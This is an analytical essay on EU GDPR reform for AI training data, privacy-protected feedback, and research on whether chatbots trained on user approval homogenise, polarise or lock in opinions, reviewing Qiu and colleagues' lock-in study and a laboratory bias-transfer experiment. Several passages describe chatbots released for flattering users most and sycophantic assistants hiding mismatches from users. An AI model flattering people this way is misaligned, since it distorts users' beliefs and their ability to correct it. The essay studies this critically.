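The EU is considering changes to the GDPR that would affect several of these arguments. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data and technology. It included a new article confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. According to a note by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, the proposed safeguards included an unconditional right to object and extra transparency.

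In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded that the new article was unnecessary because the GDPR already allowed companies to use this ground. Inside Privacy's *EU regulators issue opinion on revisions of GDPR and other data laws* reports that, if lawmakers kept the article, the regulators wanted it to mention the three-step test explicitly. They also wanted companies to tell people early about their right to object. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers not to narrow the definition of personal data.

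The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They kept the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and altered the AI article but did not remove it. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, companies wouldn't need consent but would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. People would have the right to object under the GDPR's existing Article 21.

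That right is narrower than the unconditional right to object in the Commission's version. Under Article 21, a person normally has to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can continue if it shows compelling reasons. An exception for feedback would have been hard to reconcile with the Commission's version, but Article 21 leaves a company more room to argue that a click is a new choice by the user.

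Special-category data could remain in training material only if it got there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's replies and away from third parties. This would help protect the tenant from a chatbot repeating her opinion to a stranger. It would do less about a model that had learned from her reaction to agree with people like her, since the model could do that without revealing anything about her.

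The privacy organisation noyb strongly opposes the text. In *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026), it argues that the article would make almost any use of personal data lawful in the context of AI, and it dismisses the listed safeguards because they would apply anyway. KIberblick's reading, that the balancing test survives, seems closer to the article's text, since the test is part of the legal ground the article refers to. But noyb has a point about the practical effect, because a regulator would find it harder to challenge a company's training once the law named AI development as a legitimate interest.

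None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The member states and Parliament must then negotiate with the Commission. For now, the existing GDPR applies, and current practice fits its rules on special-category data poorly.

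### Separating a rating from a release

The simplest remedy is an opt-out that still applies when a user gives feedback. Christakis recommends this, along with separate controls for training, product analysis and safety work. He would also stop companies from tying the choice about training to how long they store a conversation or whether the user can keep a chat history. King and colleagues would go further by requiring companies to ask before training on anyone's chats and to filter out personal information by default.

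The present exception brings in ratings from people who otherwise refuse training. Extending the opt-out to cover rated conversations could therefore make the people whose ratings are used even less typical of users as a whole. A company could reduce this problem by asking users at the moment of the click whether to share the conversation, for example with one button that sends only the rating and another that sends both. Some people would choose the first, and the company would at least know how many approvals were missing from its training data.

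Ratings without conversations are enough for many purposes. For example, a company can learn which version of a chatbot people prefer from only the total number of ratings for each. It could protect individuals further with differential privacy, which means adding random noise to the totals it stores or publishes so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's rating is included.

Adding noise to protect users' privacy might reduce accuracy only slightly, as Meta's heart experiment shows. The model trained most heavily on hearts gained about 280 hearts per million prompts, with a standard error of about 48. If each user can contribute at most one heart, the company could add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\epsilon$ to each total, where a smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger privacy. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, one person's heart can change the probability of any reported total by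 no more than about 10.5%. The standard error would rise only to about 52, so the gain would still be obvious.

Analyzing only aggregate totals would therefore protect the tenant's account of her illness and most of what she revealed about her politics. But a company could still use the totals to release whichever model flattered people most.

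## What homogenising and entrenching opinions mean

If a company releases whichever model flatters people most, its users' opinions might become more alike, more divided, more certain, or some mixture of these. Researchers have a word for each change, but they don't always use the words the same way.

Homogenisation makes people's views or expressions more alike, while polarisation makes them differ more, especially by splitting people into two distant camps. Entrenchment makes views more extreme, more confident or harder to change. Lock-in occurs when new evidence no longer dislodges the dominant belief.

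Entrenchment can happen to a single person, so it can accompany either homogenisation or polarisation, which happen to populations. Suppose opinions about the rent limit run from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), and the tenant is at 0.4 and the landlord at −0.4. If they move to 1 and −1, their views become more extreme and further apart. If both move to 1, their views become more extreme but identical. If both move to 0.1, and each becomes certain that lukewarm support is the only sensible position, their views become more alike and less extreme, but they hold them more confidently.

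*Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how opinions change in groups, uses "extreme consensus" for a shared extreme view. Psychologists use "group polarization" when all members of a discussion group move further in a direction some of them already favoured, even though this can make their opinions more alike.

People can agree on something without being locked in to that opinion. Nearly everyone agrees that the Earth orbits the Sun, for example, but good evidence against it could still change their minds. In their Bayesian model, Qiu and colleagues treat a loss of diversity as the observable sign of lock-in. Diversity can also fall because people have learned something true, so a researcher would still need to check whether contrary evidence would change people's minds.

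### Opinions, topics and wording

Suppose 100 residents write to the council about the rent limit with the same chatbot's help, 60 in favour and 40 against. Their letters could become more alike even if nobody changes their mind.

The chatbot might soften the opponents' drafts until some sound neutral. That would reduce the diversity of the opinions expressed, but not of the opinions residents hold. Or the chatbot might steer every letter towards the supply of flats, so that nobody mentions repairs or evictions. The letters would then cover fewer topics, though residents could still disagree about supply. Or all 100 letters might open with the same sentence but remain split 60 to 40, in which case only the wording has become less diverse.

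Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a model trained on people's preferences to write two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The model frequently gave the doctor the same name. This is a real loss of variety, but it is poor evidence about the range of political views the model can express.

A deployer can measure topics, wording and expressed opinions from its logs, but it usually needs a survey to measure what people privately think. These kinds of diversity can also affect each other. For example, undecided neighbours who read the softened letters might conclude that nobody strongly objects to the limit.

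### Ways to measure the changes

For opinions on a numerical scale, the usual measure of diversity is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If half the town is at 0.4 and half at −0.4, the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.16.

Entropy suits answers that have no natural order. If a share $p_i$ of people choose answer $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. The entropy of these responses is 1.68 bits. If a chatbot gave the most popular answer 99% of the time and divided the remaining 1% equally among the other three, the entropy of its answers would be 0.10 bits. Starnini and colleagues describe a related measure, the effective number of opinions, which is $1/\sum_i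 p_i^2$. It is 2.7 for the survey and 1.02 for the chatbot.

Variance and entropy can rank two populations in opposite orders. Starnini and colleagues ask which of two groups is closer to consensus: one with 85% on one side and 15% on the other, or one with 80% neutral and 10% on each side. If we score the answers −1, 0 and 1, the mostly neutral group is closer to consensus by variance (0.20 against 0.51) but further from it by entropy (0.92 bits against 0.61).

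Another measure is the gap between the average opinion of people above zero and the average of those below. It measures how far apart the two groups are but not their sizes, so a town split evenly can have the same gap as one with a single dissenter. *SimPol* (2026), a simulation of political beliefs in European countries, recommends treating such measures as complementary.

How divided a population appears also depends on the question. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) measured the spread of attitudes among 2.13 million people in 155 countries. Iraq was at the 15th percentile for division over social issues but the 88th for division over commitment to democracy. A chatbot could likewise narrow opinion on one subject while widening it on another.

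None of these measures can detect a change in confidence, because two people can both be at 0.4 and differ in how sure they are. Researchers have to ask about confidence separately. They can also show people evidence against their view and measure how far their opinions move, though the result is easy to misread. Suppose one person is 60% sure that rent limits reduce the number of flats and another is 95% sure. Both read a study whose results are four times as likely if rent limits have no such effect. By Bayes' rule, the less confident person should drop to 27% and the more confident one to 83%.

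The confident person moves by 12 percentage points and the other by 33, although both give the study the same weight. To find out whether people are discounting evidence, a researcher should compare the proportional change in their odds. In this example, both people's odds fall to a quarter of their earlier value.

### A shared model that returns the average

The next three small calculations can show which assumptions lead to which outcome. In each round of this simplified feedback loop, everybody consults a chatbot and changes their opinion slightly, and the deployer then updates the chatbot to match. The rates are invented, not estimates of how strongly real chatbots influence people.

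Suppose first that everyone uses the same model, which returns the average opinion $m$, and that each user moves 10% of the way towards it:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + 0.1(m - x).$$

Each round shrinks everybody's distance from the average to 90% of what it was, so the variance shrinks to $0.9^2$, or 81%. After ten rounds, the variance is $0.81^{10}$, or about 12%, of its original value. The camps that began at 0.4 and −0.4 are now at about 0.14 and −0.14, and the average hasn't moved.

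If the chatbot instead kept returning the average opinion of the people who leave ratings, the variance would fall just as fast, but the town's average opinion would move towards the raters' average, covering 65% of the distance after ten rounds.

Repeated averaging is a classical model of opinion change, and *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) summarises two standard alternatives. In one, people stay attached to their original opinions. If each round also pulled people 5% of the way back to where they started, the variance of opinion would level off at about 11% of its original value instead of falling towards zero. Opinions would homogenise but not lock in, because people would gradually return to their old views if they stopped using the chatbot.

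In the other case, people respond only to opinions fairly close to their own. If nobody moves towards a reply more than 0.3 away from their own opinion, both camps ignore a chatbot at zero and the variance of opinion doesn't change.

Experiments give these assumptions mixed support. Starnini and colleagues describe a study by Chacoma and Zanette in which people learned another person's opinion and could revise their own. Most often they kept their opinion, and next most often they moved part of the way. The choice depended on the difference in confidence between the two people, not on how far apart their opinions were. These results count against the idea that people ignore distant views, and suggest that a steady 10% shift for everybody is too simple an assumption. But another experiment in the review found that people converged more with those they felt close to.

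### A personal model that amplifies

Now suppose everyone has a personal model, perhaps created by a chatbot's memory, that makes their view 10% stronger in each round:

$$x_{\text{new}} = 1.1x,$$

with opinions stopping at −1 and 1. The two camps reach 0.94 and −0.94 after nine rounds and the ends of the scale in the tenth. Someone who starts at 0.05 takes 32 rounds to get there, and someone at exactly zero never moves.

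| Measure | Start | Shared model, ten rounds | Personal model, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the two camps | 0.4 and −0.4 | 0.14 and −0.14 | 1 and −1 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Gap between the camps | 0.8 | 0.28 | 2 |
| Entropy of "for" and "against" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The entropy doesn't change because nobody switches sides. A yes-or-no poll would therefore miss both the homogenisation and the polarisation.

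Whether a chatbot can strengthen an opinion by repeating it depends on how people respond to arguments. If people only move towards the view they hear, a reply that exactly matches their own has no effect. When each reply moves them 10% of the way, the chatbot would have to argue for an opinion of strength 0.8 to raise theirs from 0.4 to 0.44. Starnini and colleagues describe another mechanism, directional updating, in which any argument for a side pushes a person further towards that side. If people respond this way, agreement alone can make them more extreme.

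Amplification can also bring everyone to the same extreme opinion. In a town where half the people start at 0.4 and half at 0.6, everyone already favours the limit. The two groups move further apart for five rounds, but then the stronger supporters reach 1, the end of the scale, and the others catch up by the tenth round. This happens even though the personal models never show anyone the average opinion.

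### Both forces at once

A real chatbot could pull people towards a common view and also strengthen whatever view they bring to it. If amplification has rate $a$ and the pull towards the average has rate $b$, then

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + ax - b(x - m).$$

With two equal camps the average is zero, and each camp's distance from it changes by a factor of $1 + a - b$ per round, where $a$ is the amplification rate and $b$ is the pull toward the average. The camps move apart if $a$ is larger and converge if $b$ is larger. With amplification at 12% and the pull at 10%, camps that start at 0.4 and −0.4 reach the ends of the scale in 47 rounds. If amplification is 8% and the pull is still 10%, the camps converge and the variance halves in 18 rounds. A study would have to measure both rates quite precisely to predict which will happen.

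Camps of unequal size can behave differently. Suppose 60% of the town is at 0.4 and 40% at −0.4, and both rates are 10%. The two forces cancel out in their effect on the distance between the camps, but amplification still pushes the town's slightly positive average towards the limit. The variance stays the same for 22 rounds, so a researcher who tracked only variance would miss everybody drifting in the majority's direction. The minority crosses zero in round 19, and by round 33 the whole town is at 1.

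Törnberg and colleagues found a similar threshold in a simulation of 5,000 users choosing among four chatbots. The chatbots moved further apart politically when users cared enough about political fit, and the chatbots learned enough from their own audiences, to overcome a pull towards a shared baseline. Below the threshold, the initial differences didn't grow.

They also trained two copies of a small model on synthetic feedback, one mostly from Democrats and one mostly from Republicans. The copies gave different answers to 31.9% of new political questions. When both copies instead learned from feedback drawn from the whole population, they differed on 3.8%. This is evidence about how feedback changes models, not about whether the models then change users' opinions.

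If each party had its own chatbot, people could become more alike within parties while the parties stayed as far apart as before. Suppose two equal parties have average opinions of 0.2 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.16 inside each. The total variance is 0.20, and the difference between the parties accounts for 20% of it. If each chatbot returns its party's average opinion, then after ten rounds the total variance falls to about 0.06, and the difference between the parties accounts for 67% of it. Opinions are then less diverse overall, but a person's party predicts their opinion much better.

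### How pooled approval treats a minority

The shared model above returns the average opinion, but a model trained on everybody's approval may return something closer to the majority's. Suppose 60% of users like only reply A, which supports the rent limit, and 40% like only reply B, which opposes it. If the model gives A with probability $q$, its average approval is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

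This is highest when $q = 1$, so pure maximisation always gives A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this would happen even with a split of 51% to 49%.

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model softens this. If the penalty has strength $\tau$, the ideal training rule from earlier applies with $\beta = 1/\tau$, so a reply's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\tau}$. Here the rewards $r$ are the approval shares, 0.6 and 0.4. With $\tau = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the odds of A over B are

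$$\frac{e^{0.6/0.1}}{e^{0.4/0.1}} = e^2 \approx 7.39,$$

so the model gives A with probability $7.39/8.39$, or about 88%. The minority's reply appears 12% of the time, although 40% of users prefer it.

A reward model trained on choices between pairs of replies would favour the majority's reply even more. Slocum and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry rule, the odds of that reply become the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's, raised to the power $1/\tau$. In this example that is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so A appears 98% of the time. They report that developers typically use penalties ($\tau$) between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51% majority would get its preferred reply 98% of the time.

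The result also depends on the starting model. If it originally gave B nine times as often as A, then with approval shares as rewards and $\tau = 0.1$, training would raise A to only 45%. If it never gave B, no reward could introduce B. When Xiao and colleagues tested pairs of replies from a Llama 2 model, the starting probabilities were often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The penalty can therefore preserve the original model's bias as well as its variety.

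Favouring the majority is sometimes reasonable. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error, which a majority vote helps to remove. This argument is weaker for the rent limit, where people disagree because they have different interests and values.

The example also leaves out any reply that both groups might accept. If 70% of all users approved of a reply covering both sides, a model that purely maximised approval would always give that reply. Pooling makes a model one-sided only when one-sided replies get more approval than balanced ones.

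If 60% of users like reply A and 40% like reply B, always giving A satisfies 60% of them. Choosing between the replies at random, in proportion to their support, satisfies only 52%, because many people get the reply they don't like. Personalisation satisfies everyone by giving each person the reply they like. A deployer that maximises approval therefore has a reason to replace the shared model with personal ones, which removes the pull towards the majority but may amplify what people already think.

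### What recommender systems can and can't tell us

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products people see, learned from user reactions long before chatbots did. Critics have accused recommender systems of creating echo chambers, where people mostly encounter views like their own, and filter bubbles, where personalisation narrows what they see.

The evidence on echo chambers is mixed. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies and found that researchers disagree partly because they use different definitions and methods. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40 studies and found that researchers used the term "filter bubble" for three phenomena: a narrowing of what the algorithm shows, a narrowing of what users do, and a reinforcement of what users prefer. Evidence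 for one of these isn't evidence for the others, because a platform could show people a narrower range of posts without changing their opinions.

A recommender can also make people's choices more alike by showing them what others like. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment called Music Lab, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants were in eight separate groups, where they could see how often earlier members had downloaded each song. The songs' success was more unequal in these groups than among people who saw no counts, and a song's popularity varied more from group to group. Seeing the counts concentrated people's choices, partly on songs that happened to be popular early.

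A later analysis found that songs' popularity in Music Lab moved closer to their independent appeal as choices accumulated, which suggests that an early lead doesn't have to become permanent. When Hashemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI agents, the agents generally followed the crowd more than people had and were less able to correct early errors. This is a reason to be cautious about replacing users' ratings with AI judges' ratings, especially if the judges can see one another's ratings.

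A recommender chooses among things that already exist, while a chatbot can write a new argument to suit the user. Recommenders also usually fit their choices to each person, whereas Qiu and colleagues point out that developers mostly train chatbots on the preferences of all users together. Research on recommenders is therefore more useful for judging chatbots with a personal memory than for judging whether one shared chatbot pulls everybody towards the same view.

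## The lock-in hypothesis and tests of the whole loop

Few researchers have tried to study the feedback loop from end to end. Qiu and colleagues made the broadest attempt, in a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2025. Their lock-in hypothesis is that when a chatbot keeps learning from its users and they keep learning from it, the whole population eventually settles on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift. They support it with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations with OpenAI's models. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a small loop in the laboratory and measured its effect on people.

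### How people can count the same evidence twice

The mathematical model covers questions that have a true answer. Suppose 100 residents want to know how many flats their owners would withdraw if the rent limit passed. In every round, each resident makes one observation, perhaps by asking a landlord about his plans. The observations are noisy but right on average, so a resident who relied only on her own observations would tend to get closer to the truth over the rounds.

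A resident's private belief is the average of her own observations. Her aggregate belief combines that average with the chatbot's answer, giving more weight to whichever seems to rest on more evidence. The chatbot learns from aggregate beliefs, because residents tell it what they think without separating what they saw for themselves from what it told them.

One way to express the strength of a belief is as the number of observations it seems to rest on. (The paper uses precision, the reciprocal of the variance, which is proportional to this number when all observations are equally noisy.) If the chatbot gathers no evidence of its own, the strengths in round $t$ are

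$$q^{\text{user}}_t = t + \lambda_2\, q^{\text{bot}}_{t-1}, \qquad q^{\text{bot}}_t = (N-1)\,\lambda_1\, q^{\text{user}}_{t-1}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, made up of the chatbot and $N-1$ residents. The chatbot's trust in each resident is $\lambda_1$, which represents how strongly it learns from users' preferences, and each resident's trust in the chatbot is $\lambda_2$. An agent with a trust level of 1 gives the other's evidence the same weight as its own, and one with a level of 0.1 gives it a tenth of that weight. Qiu and colleagues arrange these numbers in a trust matrix, with a row and a column for every agent. The entries between residents are zero because residents talk only to the chatbot in this model.

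The residents mistakenly treat the chatbot as an independent source. Some of its evidence came from them, so they count that evidence twice. The chatbot then learns from their strengthened beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose both trust levels are 0.2, and the tenant hears of a landlord who plans to sell. The chatbot counts her observation at a fifth of its weight. Each of the 100 residents then takes in a fifth of that, or 0.04 of an observation, for a total of 4 across the town. The chatbot learns from all of them, so the second trip round the loop adds another 16 across the town. After five trips, every other resident counts the tenant's single observation as nearly 14 observations.

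### When old evidence outgrows new evidence

Each trip from the residents to the chatbot and back takes two rounds. It multiplies the weight of an old observation by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, so the threshold is

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1.$$

Below the threshold, each echo of an observation is weaker than the last, but above it the echoes grow exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate. With 101 agents, the threshold is a trust level of only 0.1 in each direction, because $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$.

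The next table gives the apparent strength of each resident's belief after 21 rounds. By then, each resident has made 21 observations and the town has made 2,100.

| Trust in each direction | Growth per trip | Observations a resident's belief seems to rest on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | × 0.25 | 27 |
| 0.1 | × 1 | 121 |
| 0.2 | × 4 | 2.3 million |

At a trust level of 0.2, observations from the first two rounds carry about three quarters of the weight, because they have passed through the loop the most times. If those observations happened to be too high, the town's estimate will stay too high. The residents still make good observations, but each new one has little effect on a belief that seems to rest on millions of them.

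Qiu and colleagues prove that a user's aggregate belief converges to the true value with probability zero above the threshold and probability one at or below it. The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private mean instead of the aggregate belief. This must be a slip, because the proof is about the aggregate belief, and the average of a person's own observations approaches the truth whatever the chatbot does. Qiu and colleagues also extend the result to trust levels that differ between people and change slowly over time.

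The theorem counts any final belief that differs from the truth as false, however small the difference. In the example with trust at 0.2, the first two rounds contain 200 observations, and their errors mostly cancel out. The town's final estimate would typically be off by about 6% of the typical error in a single observation. The residents would be far too confident in an estimate that was nearly right. They could be much further off if their early errors had a common cause, such as a misleading article they had all read, but the model assumes that errors are independent.

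The low threshold also depends on how the chatbot's trust changes as the number of users grows. If the chatbot treats the average of all residents' beliefs as one person's opinion, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$, and the loop passes the threshold only when $\lambda_2$ is above 1, meaning that residents trust the chatbot more than their own observations. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group gets larger, since a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. They don't estimate either trust level for a real chatbot, so their model doesn't show whether ChatGPT or Gemini is above the threshold.

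The same formula applies to a personal chatbot that learns from only one user. With $N = 2$, the loop passes the threshold when $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is above 1. So lock-in is still possible, as Qiu and colleagues warn, but if the two trust levels are equal, each must be ten times as high as with 100 users. Lock-in would also preserve that one user's early errors, since there would be no other users' errors to cancel them.

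The chatbot in this model has direct access to what people believe, while a deployer may have only a thumbs-up, which is weak evidence of belief. The model is a theory of what happens when people accept a chatbot's answers, and it leaves out errors in interpreting their approval.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) also describes an AI that learns from a population's beliefs and feeds them back, but people get no new evidence after the start. In that model, the AI can improve or worsen what people learn, and its output depends on whose beliefs the developer includes in the training data. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), lock-in comes from a personal assistant that doesn't update. The assistant fits the user well at first, so the user comes to trust it and use it heavily, and it then holds them to their old preferences. A sycophantic assistant makes this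 worse by hiding the mismatch that would have led the user to correct the assistant. By that account, an assistant that learned more from its users might help, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' model learning from users is half of the problem.

### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulation covered four topics from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for the young, whether the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring.

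Each agent began with a short statement of belief and shared it with the authority, which could also read other agents' beliefs. The agent then wrote an updated belief, following instructions that set how much it trusted the authority. Another model scored every belief from 0 to 1.

On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, they started in two camps with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The overall pattern held in eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs. If real people behaved like this, the loop would make their views more alike and more extreme.

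The agents' instructions may have caused some of this. The researchers told the agents that the authority had expertise in the topic, and that they "must take a unambiguous stance" after reasoning, which would have made it hard for an agent to report that it had moved to the middle of the scale. The agents also never received new evidence, so the simulation measured whether beliefs converged, but not whether they were locked in. Qiu and colleagues say they would like to run a version that includes new evidence.

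Agents based on language models can also converge without influencing one another. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, agents lost 44% of the variance in their opinions even when each ran alone, compared with 70% to 86% when they interacted in groups. Nearly all of the solo agents' loss came between the first and second rounds, while the groups kept converging after that. Interaction therefore adds to the convergence, but measuring how much requires a matched solo run, which the main simulation by Qiu and colleagues did not have.

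*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) proposes another check, which uses how far an agent moves towards one other agent's opinion to predict what a group will do. This worked for simple numerical opinions but not for discussions in ordinary language with several others, where the researchers needed a separate measure of the group's influence. Even a well-measured simulation wouldn't show how much real people resemble the agents. Hashemi and colleagues mention two 2026 experiments that suggest including people changes the results. In one, groups of only AI agents lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups that included people kept a better balance of diversity and creativity. The other, on how opinions spread, found preliminary evidence that mixed groups ended up less polarised.

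### Looking for the loop in real conversations

The third part of Qiu and colleagues' paper used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. People got free access to the models through a website in exchange for sharing their conversations. The study's version covered about a year and contained 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations whose opening text matched that of more than 75 others, because these looked like automated use.

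A language model listed the concepts, such as "climate change", that each conversation mentioned or implied. The researchers arranged about 5.4 million of these concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups nearer the root. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. For each pair, the researchers find the smallest branch that contains both concepts and divide the size of the whole tree by the size of that branch. They average this ratio over all pairs, take the logarithm, divide by the logarithm of the tree's size, and subtract the result from 1. The score is 1 if the smallest branch for every pair is the whole tree, and 0 if every concept is the same. In a tree of a million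 concepts, a set would score 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair had 1,000 concepts.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose 99% of pairs in that tree have only the root in common, and the other 1% consist of the same concept twice. The average ratio is then about 10,000, so the score is only about 0.33. A modest number of people returning to one subject could therefore lower the score a good deal. The researchers' other measures included topic entropy, which applies the entropy formula from the previous section to topics, and Jaccard distance, which measures how little the topics of two conversations overlap.

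They tested the predictions that the diversity of users' concepts would fall over time, and that the trend would turn downward when a new version of a model, trained on newer human data, replaced the old one. For the second prediction they used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes at that date. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden change in slope when the versions switch is some evidence that the new version caused it.

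The results on the first prediction were mixed. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The diversity of all concepts fell for both models.

The evidence for the second prediction was stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes in the data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. The first GPT-3.5 change also showed a significant fall on all six combinations of measure and data. Results for the second GPT-3.5 change, to a version labelled 0125, were much less consistent.

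Qiu and colleagues also followed some of the heaviest users to see whether individuals' conversations became less diverse after version changes. They adjusted for the date, the person's language, how long they had used the site, and other factors. In the table, the p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no real effect.

| Measure of diversity | Change in trend at GPT-3.5 version 0125 | Estimate for individual users |
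|---|---|---|
| Lineage, value-laden concepts (the main measure) | Down, p < 0.05 | Down, p = 0.07 |
| Lineage, all conversations | Down, p < 0.05 | Down, p = 0.50 |
| Lineage, automated use removed | Down, p = 0.15 | Down, p = 0.35 |
| Tree depth, value-laden concepts | Down, p = 0.41 | Down, p = 0.98 |
| Topic entropy, value-laden concepts | Up, p = 0.06 | Down, p = 0.04 |
| Jaccard distance, value-laden concepts | Down, p = 0.63 | Down, p = 0.03 |

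All six estimates for individual users are negative, but only two are significant, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for running six tests. The six measures use overlapping data, so their agreement on direction is weaker evidence than it appears. The estimate on the main measure came from 181 users.

### What else could explain the WildChat results

The concepts in WildChat are topics, not opinions. If the tenant asks for arguments in favour of a rent limit and the landlord asks for arguments against it, both contribute the concept "rent limit", so conceptual diversity could fall while their town stayed divided. The method can also attribute concepts to users who never typed them. In the example that the researchers gave their language model to follow, a person asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it, and the concepts related to that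 person's messages include "conspiracy theory".

The timing of the version changes is also weaker evidence than it seems. A regression kink design assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly on the same date, but a new version can change many things at once. It may write better code, refuse different requests or give longer answers, and people may then use it for different tasks. Any of these could change the slope of the diversity trend even if the model had learned nothing from its users' opinions.

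OpenAI hasn't published what data went into each version. Qiu and colleagues assume that newer versions learned from newer human data, and argue that it doesn't matter whether those data included WildChat, provided WildChat's users resemble OpenAI's users in general. They describe the dataset as free of self-selection bias. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, cautions that most users probably had links to the IT community, because of where the chatbot was hosted, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid elsewhere.

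Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, but even compared with that group, their behaviour changed differently over time. Over the study period, the share of WildChat conversations in which people asked for new text rose from 22.8% to 55.3%. Such a large change in how people used the chatbot could alter the range of concepts even if nobody's opinions had changed.

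They also found that individual Copilot users changed very little. The whole population changed about three times as much, mainly because new users arrived with different habits. This is a serious problem for any analysis that pools all users' messages. Qiu and colleagues' estimates for individual users are meant to address it, but they are also the paper's weakest results. WildChat identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses, so it may count several people as one user or one person as several.

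Habit could make a person's messages less diverse without any feedback loop. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. People settled into regular ways of making requests within a handful of conversations, and the wording and content of their requests became more consistent with experience. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started experimenting with their wording again. The lock-in hypothesis predicts nearly the opposite for a new model. But choosing a different model is not the same as receiving an update, and the study was mainly about how people phrased requests.

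Qiu and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They call their findings early-stage evidence, and say they haven't ruled out every other cause and aren't yet certain why diversity dropped after version changes. They also found that diversity tended to fall with use among heavy users but rise among light ones, perhaps because new users discover more things to do with a chatbot and people who find it unhelpful leave.

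The WildChat test is therefore evidence about changes in what people discuss after a new model arrives. It can't show whether agreement signals caused a drop in diversity, because the new version could have learned from web text, paid annotators, users' ratings or all three.

### A loop in the laboratory

Glickman and Sharot controlled what their AI learned, so they could trace a bias from people to the AI and then to other people. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

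The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. On new groups of faces, it answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time. Another 50 people first did the task alone, and after some practice they showed no bias, choosing "more sad" for 49.9% of the groups. Then, after judging each group, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched about a third of the time.

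More importantly, people learned the network's bias. The share of "more sad" judgements they made before seeing its answer for a group of faces rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, so they weren't simply copying it.

The researchers repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. This second group saw the original participants' judgements, then judged new faces and chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the original participants did. People who saw the second group's answers did not become more biased.

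Two further groups showed that both the AI's answers and the label "AI" mattered. One group saw the AI's answers but thought they came from a person, and the other saw people's answers but thought they came from an AI.

| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
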